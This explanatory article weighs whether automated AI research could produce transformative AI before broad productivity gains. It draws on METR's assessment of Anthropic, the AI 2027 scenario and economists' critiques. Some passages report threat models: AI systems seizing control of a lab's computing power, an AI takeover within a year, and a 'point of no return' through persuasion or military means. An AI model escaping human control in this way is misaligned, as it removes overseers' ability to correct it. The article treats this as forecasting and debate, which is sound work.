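# Whether transformative AI could emerge through automated AI research before broad economic gains

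## Productivity, AI research and the question of which changes first

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No existing system has done that, and forecasters disagree about when one might and what would change first. Some expect AI to raise output in offices, shops and hospitals first, and the transformation to grow out of those gains. Others expect AI to first speed up research at the few companies that build it, and the wider economy to change only once AI has become far more capable.

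Both camps found evidence for their views in 2026. AI systems can now do work that they could not do a year ago. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin reported that the best models often finished software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, could no longer design standard tasks long enough to find the models' limit. Wiblin also pointed to GDPval, an OpenAI test made of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals on it about 40 percent of the time. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human answer to that of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in under 5 percent of comparisons. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because people did the earlier grading and AI systems did the later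 grading.

National statistics show nothing comparable. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

Many people infer from such figures that transformation is not near, because a technology about to remake the economy should already have noticeably raised output per hour. The usual reply is that the first large effects may occur inside a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), which are too small a part of the economy to shift a national average. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November 2026, the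 same day the bureau released its third-quarter numbers. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they used to.

### What the productivity figures show

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, splits its growth into parts that add up:

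growth in output per hour = growth in labour quality + capital deepening + growth in total factor productivity

Labour quality rises when workers gain education or experience. Capital deepening means more or better equipment for each hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. A bakery that buys a second oven may bake more loaves per hour of work, but that gain comes from added capital, so TFP does not change. If the bakery instead rearranges its shifts and bakes more bread with the same ovens and hours, TFP rises. Economists treat TFP as the best proxy for technological progress, but because it is a residual, it also includes any errors in measuring output, labour and capital.

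Data centres are capital, so a country that builds many of them can raise its labour productivity for a while without getting more output from the same amount of machinery and hours worked.

Growth of 2.1 percent is low only by recent standards. CME Group gives annual US productivity growth of 2.0 percent for 2023, 3.0 percent for 2024 and 2.2 percent for 2025. Growth over the four quarters to the end of 2025 was 2.8 percent, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a trade paper's report of the bureau's numbers. Before the pandemic it was slower. The economist Philip Luck, in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, puts it at about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019, against 2.4 percent since 2022. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

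Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth in that quarter alone, scaled up to a yearly rate, whereas the 2.1 percent figure compares the quarter with the same quarter of 2025. Both can be correct if some of the quarters in between were weak. Productivity grew at an annualised 2.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so unless that number has since been revised, annualised growth in the first two quarters of 2026 must have averaged about 1 percent. The 2.1 percent is also measured from a high base, because productivity grew at an annualised 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

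The 5.2 percent figure is itself a revision. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked for six consecutive quarters but did not change its output figures, which raised measured productivity. That revision and the fourth-quarter gain together raised average growth for the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Given such revisions, a difference of a few tenths of a point in one year's figure is weak evidence for any conclusion.

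Luck doubts that AI caused the faster labour productivity growth since 2022. Output kept growing at about its earlier pace, while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year through 2025. He attributes this slowdown to firms shedding workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021 in the hope of a rebound. Growth in hours later fell most in the industries that had held on to the most workers, and none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted where hours would fall. He also cites a version of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. It grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent.

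Luck finds that capital has grown more slowly than before, while Sytsma's breakdown has capital deepening rising from roughly 0.3 percentage points a year in the 2010s to 0.9 since 2023. Both can be true because hours have nearly stopped growing, so capital per hour can rise faster even as capital itself grows more slowly.

Luck makes a good case against crediting AI with the recent pickup, but his industry data end in 2024, so it has little bearing on the systems of 2026. The coding agents that Wiblin says first persuaded large numbers of programmers to hand over whole projects arrived late in 2025. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed are more open than Luck to the possibility that a boom has begun. In *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, Bove (2026) reports their observation that labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP from about mid-1996,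 several years before the full benefits of the internet reached the aggregate data. If the present resembles that period, they write, a boom may already be under way and "only become clear in retrospect".

So the US data show no AI boom, but they don't rule out the early months of one. Neither reading establishes when transformative AI will arrive. Ordinary productivity growth implies that it is distant only if broad economic gains have to come first. Some forecasters use no economic data at all. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates AI capabilities instead of revenue, partly because it is unclear what level of revenue would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

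### How a lab improves its models

A better model starts with somebody's idea, perhaps a different mix of training data or a change to the network's design. An engineer turns the idea into code. The lab then trains small models with and without the change and compares them, because trying every idea at full size would cost far too much. Many ideas fail at this stage, and others help small models but not large ones.

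The lab combines the surviving ideas in a full training run, which can occupy a large share of its chips for weeks or months. It then trains the model further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose solutions software can check, such as coding tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Researchers get some of their next ideas from studying the result.

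A lab can improve its models by using more computing power for training, or through algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that yield more capability from the same training compute. Researchers often combine the two in a single quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. A lab that triples its training compute and doubles its efficiency increases its effective compute sixfold.

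Experiments and full training runs compete for the same scarce chips. Wiblin notes that the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 50 percent between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the world's available computing power was tripling every year.

AI already does much of this work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude models wrote 80 percent of the code it merged, and that each staff member was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Wiblin is not sure that even free and instant code would double the speed of the company's research. Past some point, more code is of little use, because somebody still has to choose which experiments get the chips and draw the right conclusions from them, a skill known as research taste, and the experiments still take time to run. The labs-first view depends on AI taking over these other steps too, so that each model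 helps build the next.

### Researcher uplift, the progress multiplier and the overall pace

A claim that AI has made a lab "twice as fast" could refer to any of several quantities. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of researchers and engineers. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress, compared with the same lab working without AI. The overall pace of progress is the rate at which model capability improves from all causes, including training compute.

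An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a typical research project takes twelve weeks, six of them human work and six of them waiting for experiments to run. AI then makes the staff three times as fast, a researcher uplift of 3. The human work shrinks to two weeks, the experiments still take six, and the project takes eight weeks instead of twelve. Algorithmic progress speeds up by 12/8, so the progress multiplier is 1.5. Now suppose that, before AI helped, half of each year's gain in capability came from better algorithms and half from growth in training compute. AI leaves the second half as it was, and the overall pace becomes

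0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25

times what it had been. A threefold speed-up for the staff has made the models improve a quarter faster.

In real labs, people work on something else while an experiment runs, which raises the multiplier, and AI that chose better experiments would raise it further. The multiplier falls if most of the extra effort goes into ideas not worth testing.

The overall pace can also rise without help from AI. If the same lab had used no AI but had doubled the growth rate of its training compute, its overall pace would have risen by half, twice the gain from AI. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The company's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, showed about six months' worth of progress in three months when its Mythos model arrived. Wiblin suspects that the model's unusual size may be enough to explain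 the jump.

METR's doubling refers to the overall pace of progress, so its researchers had to look separately for the cause. Lorica reports that they are confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that they tentatively attribute about 80 percent of it to AI. The implied progress multiplier depends on how much ordinary progress comes from algorithms. If algorithms account for half, as in the example, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its old rate for the total to double. Without AI, the 20 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to other factors would have raised algorithmic progress to 1.4 times its old rate, so the multiplier would be 3 divided by 1.4, or a little over 2.

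The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

### The points in dispute

Observers who accept that progress has sped up still disagree about what comes next. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats METR's report as grounds for alarm and writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. Wiblin, speaking four months before the report came out, described the opposing case. A lab that automated its entire staff would still be short of chips, and research problems tend to get harder as a field advances.

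Which changes first depends largely on how much algorithmic progress speeds up when researchers work faster but the supply of chips grows no faster, and on whether each round of improvement is large enough to produce the next. It also depends on how closely AI research resembles other work. AI systems that write excellent code still manage shops badly, and people disagree about whether the same weakness would limit their ability to choose and interpret experiments.

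A large speed-up inside a small industry might barely move national statistics, so flat figures may be weak evidence about what is happening in the labs. The companies hold the more direct records, such as scores for unreleased models and studies of how staff spend their time. If research does accelerate first, it is unclear whether the rest of the economy would follow within months or only after many years.

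## The case that AI research is automated first

The case that AI research will be automated first rests mainly on how labs train their models and who has to agree before a new tool goes into use. The difficulty of the research, which few people can do, matters less to the argument.

### Why a lab could automate its own work first

AI research is done on computers, and software can check much of it. These checks provide the feedback that reinforcement learning needs. Wiblin says METR and many others have observed that the density of feedback seems to be the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. He adds that AI companies have put more effort into coding than into any other skill, partly because programmers are expensive and partly because a model that codes well speeds up the company's own research.

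Other parts of a researcher's job give slower and vaguer feedback. Wiblin warns that coding is a shrinking part of lab staff's work, and that automation of the messy, long-running tasks in the rest of the job could lag behind by many years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI also develops research taste later than coding skill, because taste has longer feedback loops and less training data. The fictional lab closes the gap within months by using its automated coders to build research exercises for training. Early evidence suggests that AI could acquire research taste. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

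A lab can also start using a new tool the day it works. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnoses has to satisfy regulators, and a bank has to retrain staff and connect the tool to old software. A lab owns the code it wants to improve, employs people who build such tools, and doesn't need a customer's approval. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US Defense Department starts buying more AI services in late 2026 but integrates them slowly because of its procurement process. By then, the lab's own research has been speeding up all year.

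A lab has its best model before anyone else does and decides how long to keep it private. OpenBrain, the company in the scenario, has Agent-3 in March 2027 but sells no version of it until July, when it releases a weaker one at a tenth of the cost. But a lab that keeps its best model private gives up income it needs, since, as Wiblin notes, sales help pay for research and training. If the lab sells the model instead, the same abilities spread through the economy.

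Automating AI research involves relatively few jobs. OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027, resembles a tech company of about 3,000 people, and AI needs to take over only the research part of their work. To noticeably change national economic statistics, AI would have to change the work of millions of people in hundreds of occupations.

Those few jobs matter because their product is a better model. A lab that automates its research gets a model that is better at research than the last one and can then repeat the process, whereas a supermarket chain that automates its tills only gets cheaper tills. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, describes an opposing view. If smarter AI needs more chips, and making more chips requires AI to automate more of the economy, then AI and the economy advance together over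 decades. Those who expect research to be automated first reply that researchers can also find better ways to use the chips they have, which has supplied about half of the gains since 2020. Sceptics answer that researchers need chips to test new methods too.

The argument requires AI research to speed up before slower-moving firms have changed how they work, and by enough for their delay to matter. This could happen even if AI is also good at ordinary jobs.

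### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Kokotajlo made an early form of this argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), which objected to the habit of judging AI's progress by gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Two AI researchers had used this measure in their definitions. Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, and Paul Christiano had defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Others had told Kokotajlo that transformative AI must be at least five years away, since otherwise AI would already have had massive economic uses.

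Kokotajlo replied that more capable AI would cause faster growth, but only after a delay. He compared forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel consumption from global temperatures. He cared more about another effect of capable AI, the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from it. Each effect requires its own set of capabilities and follows them after its own delay. He thought anyone who expects the two effects to arrive together has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

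He gave reasons why growth might be the slower of the two. Speeding up the world economy may require companies to design new products and robots, build factories and displace established competitors, which could take years. New abilities also tend to appear first in models that are very expensive to run. AI cannot replace workers in large numbers until it is cheaper than they are, but a single model that costs a million dollars a day could still be enough to gain political power. Similarly, a lab that wants faster research can afford a model that would be too expensive to use for accounting.

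Automated research was only one of his routes to a point of no return, alongside military takeover, mass persuasion and superpowers that hoard their best systems. In this scenario, which he called a "sonic boom" in research tools, the tools improve so fast that by the time AI has pushed world growth above 3 percent a year, researchers have already built far more dangerous successors.

Kokotajlo cited European colonial expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He called the analogy far from perfect, but it does show that power can shift before output does. However, those conquests took two centuries, and they don't help predict whether automated research would outpace the adoption of AI elsewhere.

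Kokotajlo did not regard his case as conclusive, and wrote that the point of no return might instead coincide with faster growth or come years after it. He also considered the objection that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some acceleration in growth should come first. He answered that faster growth might require AI to automate, at a guess, 30 percent of human tasks, and that AI that capable might well be able to cause a point of no return too. He accepted that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better signal than world output, so he thought the economy might show some sign. When a reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested looking at individual countries, he agreed this was better but thought most of his points also applied to the GDP of the most technologically advanced country.

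### The order of events in AI 2027

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and then became the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario centred on automated research. He and his co-authors chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario has two endings, and the table follows the one in which OpenBrain and its Chinese rival keep racing.

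| Date in the scenario | Inside OpenBrain | Progress multiplier | Outside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps researchers to write code | 1.5 | OpenBrain releases Agent-1, and some workers automate routine tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 | No release, but the job market for junior programmers is already in turmoil |
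| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4 | No release |
| June and July 2027 | AI does most of the research | 10 | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, and hiring of new programmers nearly stops |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 | No release |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 far exceeds humans at every cognitive task | Not given | Officials consult Agent-5, businesses buy software it has designed, and GDP is "ballooning" |
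| 2028 | Agent-5 controls nearly all of the company's computing power | Not given | Public release, job losses and new factories that build robots |

The multiplier rises much more slowly than the supply of labour. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier is still only 4, because extra code brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research take time. In June the company uses 6 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers and 25 percent for experiments. The multiplier is then 10, which makes the overall pace of progress about five times normal.

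In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, most of the economic change comes after superintelligence. Its public release in 2028 sharply raises economic growth, and AI then directs the building of factories whose robots help build more factories. By the end of that year, the factories produce a million robots a month. This robot economy would double in about a year on its own, compared with about twenty years for today's human economy. In AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026), Lifland describes an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, followed by an industrial explosion in 2028.

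So far events have moved somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. Revenue, however, is ahead of the scenario. The fictional OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, while Wiblin put Anthropic's annualised revenue in May at $47 billion, which suggests that customers are adopting AI sooner than predicted.

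This record gives only limited support to the labs-first view. The forecasts up to 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The events that would put research ahead of the economy, such as a lab automating its coding and withholding the result, are forecast for 2027 and 2028.

### The milestones and the forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project now forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is a coding AI that a leading lab would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a lab would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. A lab with an AC might still need people to choose its experiments, and a SAR might still be poor at law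 or medicine. Each milestone is defined by what AI can do, so a lab could reach any of them before AI affected GDP.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published their individual forecasts for the arrival of an AC.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
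| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland had given only even odds that a lab would have an AC, which is easier to build than a SAR, by January 2030.

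The forecasters' biggest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They read it as implying that AI has sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 percent. AI research may be accelerating faster than the forecasters expected, or METR's uncertain estimate may be too high. The forecasters also wrote quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

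All of these dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August the group clarified that it forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The November forecast also excludes any substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters call for one. If companies or governments follow their advice, the absence of a SAR at the end of 2027 will not show that the forecast was wrong.

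In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He thinks a lab with a SAR would quickly reach TED-AI by using the SAR to build better models. He also reports that Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff Kokotajlo criticised in 2020, now expects very rapid progress soon. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause.

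### How ordinary the economy would look

People who expect research to change first can still disagree about what the economy will look like at that point. The strong claim is that transformative AI arrives while output is still growing at its usual rate. The weak claim is that research speeds up first and the economy follows within a year or two.

In a 2020 post, Kokotajlo presents the strong claim as a serious possibility. In one of his examples, world economic growth goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent "without stopping at 30%", and the point of no return has already passed by then. Even in that example, weaker AI systems earn large profits beforehand and the public is alarmed.

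AI 2027 makes the weak claim. In its scenario, GDP is rising fast by December 2027, three months after Agent-4 appears. That December is also probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control, so they lose it while the economy is already booming.

The August and November 2026 forecasts include dates for capabilities but not for GDP, though Lifland's reasoning fits the weak claim better. In August he shortened his estimate of the time from an AC to more advanced AI because he expects AI to automate chip production and the wider economy during that period. This automation could shorten the time only if the economy began to change before the more advanced AI arrived.

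Mowshowitz distinguishes between when a system exists and when it affects the physical world. He considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity could pass a point of no return in 2027, so he in effect gives the strong claim a low probability. Christiano's warning is closer to the strong claim. If a takeover happened within a year, world output would not have time to complete the four-year doubling in his old definition.

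If the weak claim is right, output per hour should climb within a year or two of the first SAR, and flat figures after that would be strong evidence against it. Until a lab has a SAR, both claims imply ordinary growth, which people who expect no transformation also predict. If the strong claim is right, there would be no warning in the productivity figures, so people who hold it have to argue from evidence inside the labs.

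## The case that broad economic change comes first, or that change stays gradual

People who doubt that automated AI research will produce transformative AI before broad economic gains disagree about what will happen instead. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI slightly too weak to transform the world would still be valuable enough to speed up the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing in 2025 for the research group Epoch AI, expected AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it could do all of a researcher's job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think economic change will take decades whatever happens inside the labs.

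### Christiano's continuity argument

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* argues that economic growth should rise before it becomes explosive, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one. Before anyone builds AI that can cause explosive growth, somebody will have built slightly less capable AI, which should have almost as large an effect. In Christiano's illustration, AI that can make world output grow by 100 percent a year arrives some years after AI that can make it grow by 50 percent.

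This reasoning underlies the test that Kokotajlo criticised, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Christiano also expected output to double over eight years before it doubles over two. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9 percent a year, and doubling in four requires about 19 percent. At 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

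Even a sudden change could pass this test. Suppose world output grows by 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in four successive years and then by 100 percent in the fifth. Output doubles over the first four years, so the test is passed, even though annual growth rose from a near-ordinary 5 percent to 100 percent within four years. If growth in the first four years had instead been 3, 3, 10 and 50 percent, output would have risen by only 75 percent and the test would have been failed. Christiano called his scenario a "slow" takeoff, but he meant a smooth one. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff could be faster in calendar time than an abrupt one.

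Christiano thought the best objection to his argument for gradual change was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species are closely related, yet humans have vastly more power over the world, so AI one step short of transformative might be nearly useless. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at science, whereas developers try to make every model useful. Another objection is that AI will improve itself, and he answered that weaker AI will do so too, only more slowly. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to his argument and, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

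The weak point in this case is the delay Kokotajlo stressed between what AI can do and what it adds to output. Christiano expected AI to become quicker to deploy as it became more capable. That supports the case only if companies have time to adopt each generation. In AI 2027, AI improves in steps, but only eight months separate Agent-2 from Agent-4, so a hospital or a bank could hardly install one agent before the next replaced it.

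A lab can use each agent immediately. If weaker AI is already valuable, it should already be speeding up AI research, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that it is. Gradual progress in AI therefore fits quite well with the view that automated research comes before broad economic gains. Christiano's argument for a four-year doubling of world output also assumed that years would pass between one level of AI and the next. That assumption is hard to reconcile with his recent warning about an AI takeover.

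### Erdil and Barnett on the value of research

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all suggested that much of AI's benefit will come through research and development (R&D). In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that this is very likely wrong.

Their main evidence is a breakdown of US growth between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year, with TFP growth supplying about 0.8 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes roughly 0.2 points to privately financed R&D. The economists Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a quarter of TFP growth to public R&D, which adds another 0.2 points. Together, private and public R&D account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or 21 percent.

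The division is correct, but it may understate research's contribution to growth. Growth accounting counts a new machine as capital deepening even when a firm bought it only because research had made it worth having. The standard growth model includes this effect of research on investment. If labour's share of output is 0.6, the figure Erdil and Barnett use, each point of TFP growth eventually adds about 1.7 points (1/0.6) to growth in output per hour. R&D then contributes about 0.67 points (0.4/0.6), or 35 percent of the total. If all TFP growth came from R&D, which Erdil and Barnett call an unsupported assumption, its share would be 70 percent. "About a fifth" is therefore a low estimate of how much growth would disappear without research.

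Erdil and Barnett's claim about value doesn't depend on that fraction alone. They estimate that a 1 percent increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of the same increase in R&D. Even if R&D drove all TFP growth, they put its effect at about 0.3 percent, half that of labour. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. A company that sells AI should therefore find most of its customers outside research. But they accept that AI that automated only R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, several times what R&D contributes now.

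AI could produce nearly all of its economic value outside research and still automate research first. Erdil and Barnett make a separate argument about the order, based on the tasks researchers do. They judged that 6 of 14 tasks that the O*NET occupational survey lists for medical scientists needed only abstract reasoning, and only one of those 6 was among the five most important tasks. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classed many as needing physical presence or complex use of a computer.

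Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI would need to work with people, operate ordinary software and keep a complicated project on course for a long time to do a researcher's whole job. AI with those abilities could also do a large share of routine jobs, so they expect several disruptive waves of automation, spread over years or decades, before science and technology speed up sharply. They also doubt that AI could keep accelerating its own software research without more chips for experiments.

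Medical scientists' work is a poor guide to work in AI labs. Their most important task in the survey is following safety procedures with toxic materials, and they also prepare tissue samples. AI researchers do neither, but both jobs require judgement over a long project.

Results from 2026 give Erdil and Barnett some support on that narrower point. AI now at least matches professionals on most GDPval tasks. In August, however, a team including Narayanan and Kapoor found that AI agents could not complete an open-ended AI research project to a publishable standard. The comparison is rough because GDPval does not test whole jobs and the research test used different models.

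Critics of the essay answer that ability alone does not decide which jobs AI takes over first. If the first AI workers are expensive to run, employers will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are highly paid. Research also tolerates mistakes better than work such as surgery does, because one brilliant idea can make up for ten bad ones. Governments might also want automated research on chips or weapons more than faster growth, since such research could add more to national power.

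Replying to some of the criticism, Barnett said he expects AI to match or exceed people at virtually everything in the long run, and sees no conflict between that and the essay. He also denied belittling technological progress, which in his view depends on infrastructure, tools and supporting labour as well as formal R&D. He restated his thesis as the claim that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. This answers the criticism that he undervalued technology, but not the objection about timing, because the claim could hold even if a lab automated its research years before other employers automated much.

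### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products. People and companies then have to adopt the products and reorganise around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades. Their term "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity.

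In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan used electricity as his main example. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and left everything else in place, which did not work. Over about 40 years, they learned to send power where they needed it and to rebuild the factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan thinks the equivalent reorganisation for AI has not really begun, even in software engineering, where coding agents spread early.

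Narayanan also thinks companies have practical reasons to hold back. His group measured models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70 percent on a test might succeed every time on 70 percent of the tasks, so a company can give it those tasks. It might instead fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every task, which makes it close to useless for unsupervised work. According to Narayanan, none of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguishes between these two cases.

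Slow adoption could slow AI progress itself. In the 2025 exchange *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss agents that book travel. To learn, such an agent has to encounter the unusual cases that real customers bring, but those customers may not want to be test subjects. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle these cases, but often only by doing real work inside organisations. Progress is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences.

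By those criteria, AI research should be easier to automate than most work. A lab is a real organisation with its own records of how researchers work, and a failed experiment uses up chips and time but rarely harms a customer. Narayanan's speed limit is therefore weaker for AI research than for most jobs. His case that research will also be slow to automate rests instead on the difference between tasks that software can check and tasks that require judgement.

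#### A test of open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that difference directly. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional credit for chips, and web access. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

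The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed promising directions, similar to those the human authors had taken, but abandoned them based on results from small or synthetic datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

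A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run on OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all of the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably does not fully explain them. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with Opus 5 and Fable 5. The existing results do not contradict P-Zero Research's finding on research taste, because that finding covered only tasks with verifiable answers.

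In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to bring quick gains where success is easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, but they do not expect these gains to add up to explosive progress. Steps that AI cannot speed up would limit the overall pace. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with. If AI did that third a hundred times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only about 1.5 times as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that new bottlenecks may appear once the present ones are gone. They describe AI's poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved problem and do not claim it is permanent.

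#### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor now give recursive self-improvement more weight than they once did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In his July keynote, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He thinks a lab could achieve it in some form, but that the term is too broad. It could mean software that automatically tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that work, or AI that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. He thinks AI is still very far from the second.

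He also denied that self-improvement would lead automatically to economic change. Companies would still have to make AI reliable and connect it to their existing systems, and governments would have to rewrite regulations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, that will study such bottlenecks and run regular tests of open-ended research. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. The announcement appeared on 10 November, the day Lifland and colleagues forecast a SAR for 2027.

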